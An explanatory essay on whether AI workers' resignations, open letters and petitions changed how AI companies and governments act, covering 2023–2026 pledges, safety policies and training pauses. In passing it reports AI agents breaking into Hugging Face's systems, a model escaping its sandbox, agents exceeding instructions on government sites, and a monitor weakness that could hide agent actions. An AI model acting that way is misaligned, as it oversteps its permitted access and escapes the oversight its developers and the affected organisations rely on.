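Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks affected the company. He said that Google had acted very responsibly. At 75 and with an established reputation, he had less to lose than most researchers.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so the argument for refusing applies directly to his work. He explained that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). The previous July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Coxon said that such incidents had added to his fears, but he described the decision as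 "mostly a gradual emotional thing" (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

Coxon's company could probably replace him, but it couldn't stop people from listening to him. Colleagues had been saying similar things in a private group chat, and one wrote approvingly that he had made these views public. Employees at several companies then urged their executives to pause development. So the calculation with 300 refusals underestimates what one person can do if her refusal changes what others expect. But most resignations get no such attention, so it would be a mistake to generalise from his.

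Resignations are also hard to count as refusals. NDTV lists Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, among people who quit over "fears of AI doom", and calls him its safety chief. But CNN (2026) reports that he didn't say why he was leaving, and that Anthropic says he wasn't its head of safety. Sharma did write that he had seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". Alex Turner agreed with Coxon about the danger, but NDTV reports that he left Google DeepMind after it signed a drone deal with the Pentagon, which is a different reason for leaving.

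Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety and moved to Anthropic, where, according to Fortune, he would do "basically the same job". The move makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, and competition for researchers like him gives companies a reason to take safety seriously. Coxon, who had worked for both companies, thought neither was careful enough.

### Staying

Many people who agreed with Coxon stayed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Zeteo asked whether finding such a plan wasn't his job. It is, which gives him a reason to stay, since nobody can find one without doing the research. But if he is right that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to find one, he also has a reason to oppose building superintelligence in the meantime.

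Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% higher chance that people survive. Nobody can offer him that trade, and refusing alone would give him only one chance in a thousand of causing a slowdown, even if every total in the example above were equally likely. A conditional pledge would come closer to that trade, because he would give something up only if enough others did too.

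In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reports that it aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to leave should also ask how to use their "leverage in staying". Leverage is a good reason to stay only for somebody who is prepared to use it, not for somebody who has never objected to anything. An engineer who would refuse to hide a failed safety test, or would join colleagues in refusing to start a dangerous training run, has some power over her employer that she would lose by resigning.

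### Asking for the right to warn

Employees can't help outsiders judge the danger if contracts forbid them to talk about it. In the "right to warn" letter of 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees "are among the few people who can hold them accountable", as The Hill reported, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked advanced AI companies to promise not to make any agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism".

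Like the five public texts, this letter asked others to act and didn't commit its signers to anything. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, which suggests that they didn't feel safe even asking for protection. The request was modest, because a company could have granted it without stopping or delaying any model. It also counters one objection to staying at a company, that a worried employee there can do nothing for people outside it.

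Priya may reasonably disagree with Coxon about resigning, but it is much harder to justify silence about a specific danger that her employer is hiding. Nobody outside can weigh the risks and benefits for themselves without that information. She might lose her job for speaking up, and the protections that the 13 asked for would reduce that risk.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The text of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is short, and its argument runs as follows:

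1. AI could make the future much better, but that isn't guaranteed.
2. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI becomes more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.
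4. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing the whole field deliberately don't exist yet.
5. So the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They were asking for brakes, not for anyone to brake. NDTV was wrong to describe this as a letter "calling for a slowdown".

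The number of signatories grew quickly. The programmer akrolsmir saved a copy on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) with 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The site later showed 1,171, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after publication, and Willison gives 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis, who both signed the 2023 extinction statement, aren't among the leading names on the site.

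Unlike most signatories of the earlier texts, these people work for the companies that build the most capable systems. But they were a small minority of the staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count for the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
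| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn totals are rough and include lawyers and salespeople, so the share of researchers who signed may have been higher. Senior people were especially likely to sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI said that progress might eventually become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic gave its support because its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. None of the three promised to slow down under any particular conditions.

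Like the pause letter, the signatories' statement is a request that commits them to nothing, so Priya could sign it and keep training models without breaking her word. The signatories also differed on whether a slowdown was necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that people must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Dean Ball, who worked at OpenAI by July 2026, signed this statement after criticising the 2025 one on superintelligence. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

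Nate Soares, who signed the 2025 statement, thought the new one still played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was somewhat or very likely to collapse, the authorities would close it, and its engineers wouldn't begin by saying it could make commuting much better. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was greater than the text suggests, but thought the careful wording had won over people who would have refused to sign a stronger one. He is probably right, since Ball's comments suggest that Ball wouldn't have signed a call to slow down immediately.

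The best excuse for staying is that stopping alone is futile, and the statement does address it. If Priya keeps training models only for that reason, she ought to support whatever would let people stop together, and signing is an easy way to start. But signing is so easy that it doesn't show she would stop. More than 1,100 people signed, far more than the 300 in the example, and none of them promised to stop if the others did. One more sentence could have made the statement a conditional pledge, though Amodei and Pachocki probably would not have signed it.

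Some later pledges were about money. By November 2026 Coxon had pledged to donate his shares, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, which makes it harder to accuse him of warning people for profit. Anthropic's founders pledged much more to charity, about $112 billion, but Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) points out that the value of their pledge depends on the company's share price. The founders can keep this pledge without changing how they build AI, and they will have more to give away if the company does well. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October, but anyone could join, so taking part didn't commit AI researchers to stopping their work. Amodei came closer to a commitment about conduct in a second essay on slowing AI development. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, from early December, the essay described steps that Anthropic had taken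 without waiting for its rivals.

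## Whether the statements changed practice

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model, which is part of what the pause letter's signatories had asked every laboratory to do in March 2023. The postponement alone doesn't show that the letter worked, because companies also respond to accidents, laws, customers and each other. To credit a statement with a change, we need to know that somebody behaved differently partly because of it.

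### Talk and practice

An organisation changes its practice when it does something it would not otherwise have done. An AI company might train a model later, test it for longer or keep it off the market. A government might pass a law or pay for inspectors. A company has not changed its practice if its head gives a speech about safety but its engineers carry on as before.

A written safety policy is harder to classify, because outsiders who read only the published policy can't tell whether it changed what the company does. A restaurant sign telling cooks to wash their hands changes practice if they start washing them, but not if they ignore the sign or always washed their hands. An inspector who reads only the sign can't tell which of these is true.

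### Four tests

Suppose the parents at a school petition for a speed bump, and the council later builds one. Four questions help to decide whether the petition deserves some of the credit:

1. *Did it come first?* The parents can't take credit for a bump that the council had already ordered.
2. *Did the council cite it as a reason?* The council's minutes are better evidence than the parents' newsletter.
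3. *Is there a plausible path?* Somebody who read the petition must have been able to influence the decision.
4. *Does a common cause explain both?* If a car hit a child outside the school in May, the accident may have led to the petition and the bump.

The obvious common cause for the 2023 texts is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which alarmed scientists and politicians at about the same time. For the events of 2026, it is a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems.

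These tests provide some evidence but not proof. A council can act on a petition without mentioning it, or cite one to justify a decision it had already made. If an accident prompted both the petition and the council's action, the fact that the petition came first is much weaker evidence that it influenced the council. The petition might still be the reason the council built a speed bump instead of putting up a sign.

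The 2015 research letter does well on the second test, since Elon Musk cited its signatories as his reason for donating $10 million. However, he was funding research rather than changing how a company builds AI.

### Sixteen companies and their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in July 2024. Unlike the signatories of the five texts, these companies made promises about their own conduct, so outsiders can check whether they kept them.

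*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models and look for faults. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company and settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

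The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they score at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The lower average fits their statement that 11 companies scored zero.

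Their highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, is also misleading, because half of the companies don't make systems that produce either and so got full marks by default.

The scores depend entirely on what companies chose to publish. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, and a company might sensibly keep its security arrangements secret. So a zero means the researchers found no adequate document, not that the company did nothing. A point doesn't prove much either. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the answers, compared with about half if they had guessed at random, so the wording evidently left a lot to judgement.

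The biggest obstacle to measuring a change in practice is that nobody scored the companies before they made the promises. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the first group's high scores are partly due to which companies were willing to sign, rather than to any effect of signing.

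It is even harder to credit the open letters with the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. The first companies signed in July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement. They promised to apply the commitments to models "overall more powerful" than the best ones then available, including GPT-4. This resembles the threshold in the pause letter, but GPT-4 was the obvious comparison for anybody writing rules about the next generation of models. In the passage that Wang and colleagues quote, the White House described its purpose as safety, security and trust and did not mention a letter. The letters came early enough that they could have influenced the commitments, but the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains them about as well.

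### Company safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that the policy lists safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. The original version included a pledge to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies over the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such policies and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep within their own limits.

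The pause letter may not deserve credit for these policies, although they came after it and include something like a pause. Its signatories had asked laboratories to stop at once, before anyone trained a more powerful model, while the companies promised to stop later if their own tests found a danger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute behind the letter, did not regard this as success. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) complained that even careful companies planned to experiment until their systems were "manifestly dangerous" and only then consider a pause, which he compared to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff.

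In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it backed a pause on the condition that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". In Bicchieri's terms, Anthropic had become a conditional follower, willing to comply only if it believed enough others would. A binding promise from its competitors on the same terms would have created a conditional pledge, but none is known to have made one.

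Some people doubted that Anthropic meant it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The company had been vague about how a pause would work, beyond pointing to arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles. It is also easy to offer a pause that depends on competitors in several countries if you expect them to refuse.

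A panel of outside experts also grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute itself isn't neutral, because it organised four of the five texts. The grades also predate Anthropic's change of policy and everything that companies did in 2026.

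### The pauses of 2026

In early June 2026, OpenAI still held that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

| Company and date | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | some training of its most advanced models | an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for tests |
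| OpenAI, 25 September to 1 October 2026 | training and testing of its most capable models | a research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 or later | the first stage of training for its next model | better security and alignment; no incident |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first halt on 18 August, although Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. Reports also differ on the reason for the second pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon connects the two events, while the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) connects the pause to a configuration error that let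 a research model reach the internet that month. In both accounts, the cause was OpenAI's trouble with its own agents, and neither mentions an open letter as a reason.

OpenAI's pauses were real changes in practice. During the second, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. But it resumed training on 1 October, only six days after announcing the pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause of at least six months that included every important company and that outsiders could verify. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production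 safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

Anthropic's delay is the closest any of these companies has come to the request in the pause letter, because it did not follow a recent failure. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

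Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works twice as fast but stops completely for six weeks still does as much in a year as it would have done in 92 weeks at the old speed (46 × 2). Anthropic didn't stop completely, since smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay can therefore slow Anthropic and still leave it moving much faster than in 2025.

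Other parts of the announcement may last longer than the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research more capable successors. This resembles the control over self-improving systems that the Asilomar principles called for in 2017, but Amodei presents it as a first step towards a legal speed limit. Two weeks is short, and Anthropic can drop the experiment at any time, as it dropped its pledge to pause.

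The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, but the rise doesn't show that they were rewarding caution, because one day's price can reflect other news.

### What Amodei gave as his reasons

In September, before the delay, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought every leading company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and acknowledged that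 Anthropic had had less serious incidents of its own.

Amodei mentions the 2023 pause letter, but only to say that the idea of pausing "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The second test requires an actor to cite a letter as a reason, not just mention it, and Amodei cites this one as a proposal he still thinks was wrong.

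Amodei's objection is only partly fair to the signatories. They wanted time to set up audits, regulators and liability rules as well as to do research, and governments could have started on the first three without powerful models to study. Amodei now thinks more time would be useful for public debate as well as research.

A different petition is more likely to have influenced him. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, in which AI employees asked for tools to slow AI down. His essay came six weeks later, used the same phrase and linked to the petition's website. The petition probably gave him a name for his proposal and showed him that his staff would support it. But he might well have written a similar essay without it, because one of his reasons was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the petition came out.

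Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks companies should start setting standards together before any law passes, because legislation takes time.

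Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities wouldn't solve the problem Amodei described, since a company was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

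Altman's promise to admit evaluators shows how one company's example can influence another. He made it after Anthropic made its own, and he mentioned Amodei by name. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same staff and customers. The Hugging Face attack gave both companies a reason to admit evaluators, but OpenAI immediately adopted Anthropic's particular version of the idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a quieter form of this influence. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

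He also reports that outside evaluators at these companies haven't received the full access employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Giving evaluators any access is still a change in practice, but a smaller one than the companies promised.

Amodei continues to call a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would distinguish between two reasons for opposing a pause. Someone who objects only because rivals would continue might join a worldwide agreement, but someone who thinks the benefits of AI outweigh its risks would still refuse.

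### OpenAI's proposed limit

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

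Altman and Brockman's proposal is much closer to the 2025 superintelligence statement, which Altman apparently didn't sign, than to anything OpenAI had said in 2023. But the statement's signatories wanted a ban until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public accepted it. Altman and Brockman want a series of hurdles, and they haven't said who would decide whether a company had cleared one. Anews traces their proposal to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rather than to any open letter. Pachocki had signed the employees' petition in July, so that petition is a more plausible influence on the proposal than the 2025 statement.

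The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and if it gives it one in four, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. For a text of n words, the general formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. This is more definite than "more powerful than GPT-4". Still, companies would need to test their models on the same text, and make sure that no model had already seen it in training. A model's perplexity also doesn't show what it will do when it has access to the internet and a list of tasks.

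So far the statements have mostly not changed practice. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity results over time, which would be a modest change. It also cited the "real competitive cost" of its September pause as a reason for common rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The signatories of the pause letter tried to avoid the same problem by asking every laboratory to stop together.

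### Governments

The institute behind the pause letter made its largest claims about the letter's effect on politics. Aguirre wrote a year later that the letter had "sparked a global debate". He admitted that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up, but he pointed to three government measures: President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act. He did not say outright that the letter had caused them.

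The best evidence of influence is for the extinction statement, and it comes from the Bletchley summit. The British government announced an international summit on AI safety the week after the statement appeared. On 26 October 2023, six days before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Creating a public body for this purpose is a change in practice. The summit then produced the declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on identifying and reducing the risks, though the declaration is mostly talk.

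Sunak's speech passes the second test more clearly than anything the companies have done. But his government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, and the new institute grew out of that taskforce. The statement therefore didn't start this work, which was probably a response to ChatGPT. It seems to have helped ministers explain why extreme risks deserved attention, and it may have influenced what the institute studied.

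The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and governments had begun adding rules for general-purpose AI before the pause letter appeared. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act responded to the pause letter with their own. They thought some of it alarmist but agreed with its core message, and promised rules designed for the most powerful models. The final Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. The pause letter deserves some credit for the attention those members gave the subject, but crediting it with the Act, or even with the idea of regulating such models, would be an exaggeration. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September 2023,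 after the Parliament had voted for its version of the rules.

In the United States, Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump cancelled it. He has since signed orders to limit state regulation and chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release, as TVW reports. Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. The California legislators relied on a report by experts the governor had convened, not on an open letter. California's earlier resolution supporting the Asilomar principles did cite an open text, but it did not change anyone's duties.

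A law can also change what companies write more than what they do. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own decisions. An inspector who read only the SB 53 framework might learn little about how the company decides whether to release a model, though having two documents doesn't prove that it does less than the law requires.

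On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". Amodei noted that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. His essay had appeared 17 days earlier and Anthropic signed the accord, so the essay could easily have influenced it. But the summer's break-ins gave everyone the same reason to act, and the White House had other proposals to draw on. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord is voluntary, so it will count as a change in practice only if somebody checks what the companies do.

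### Did the letters speed up the race?

Some people think the warnings did harm. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) concluded that the pause letter hadn't worked and that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun", because companies big and small had rushed into AI in the following six months. A stronger version of this view is that the letters advertised AI, since an investor who reads that famous scientists think a technology could end civilisation may conclude that it will soon be extremely valuable.

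The case for blaming the letters has to pass the same four tests as the case for praising them. The rush came after the pause letter, and the letter could plausibly have contributed to it by influencing investors. But Gizmodo doesn't identify an investor or company that gave the letter as a reason, and ChatGPT is a very strong common cause of both the letter and the rush. It had attracted an enormous number of users within a few months, which gave investors much better evidence of demand than a warning could. Companies were also already racing before the letter, which is why the signatories asked them to stop.

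There is better evidence that worry about AI, as distinct from the letters, helped to create competitors. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, despite his warnings about advanced AI, might have done more than anyone to speed up its development. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Amodei writes that his concern about the risks eventually led to the founding of Anthropic, which was meant to show that a company could build AI carefully. He argues that a careful company sets the best example when it is in the lead, but concedes that leading also "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz draws the harsher conclusion that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

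The open letters may have contributed a little to the founding of AI labs by making worry about extinction risk respectable. But DeepMind was founded in 2010, before any of the five texts, and Yudkowsky's warnings are older still. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021, two years before the pause letter. The 2015 letter came early enough to have influenced both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Musk signed it the same year he helped found OpenAI. However, he had been warning about AI publicly since 2014, so his existing worry explains both the signature and the company.
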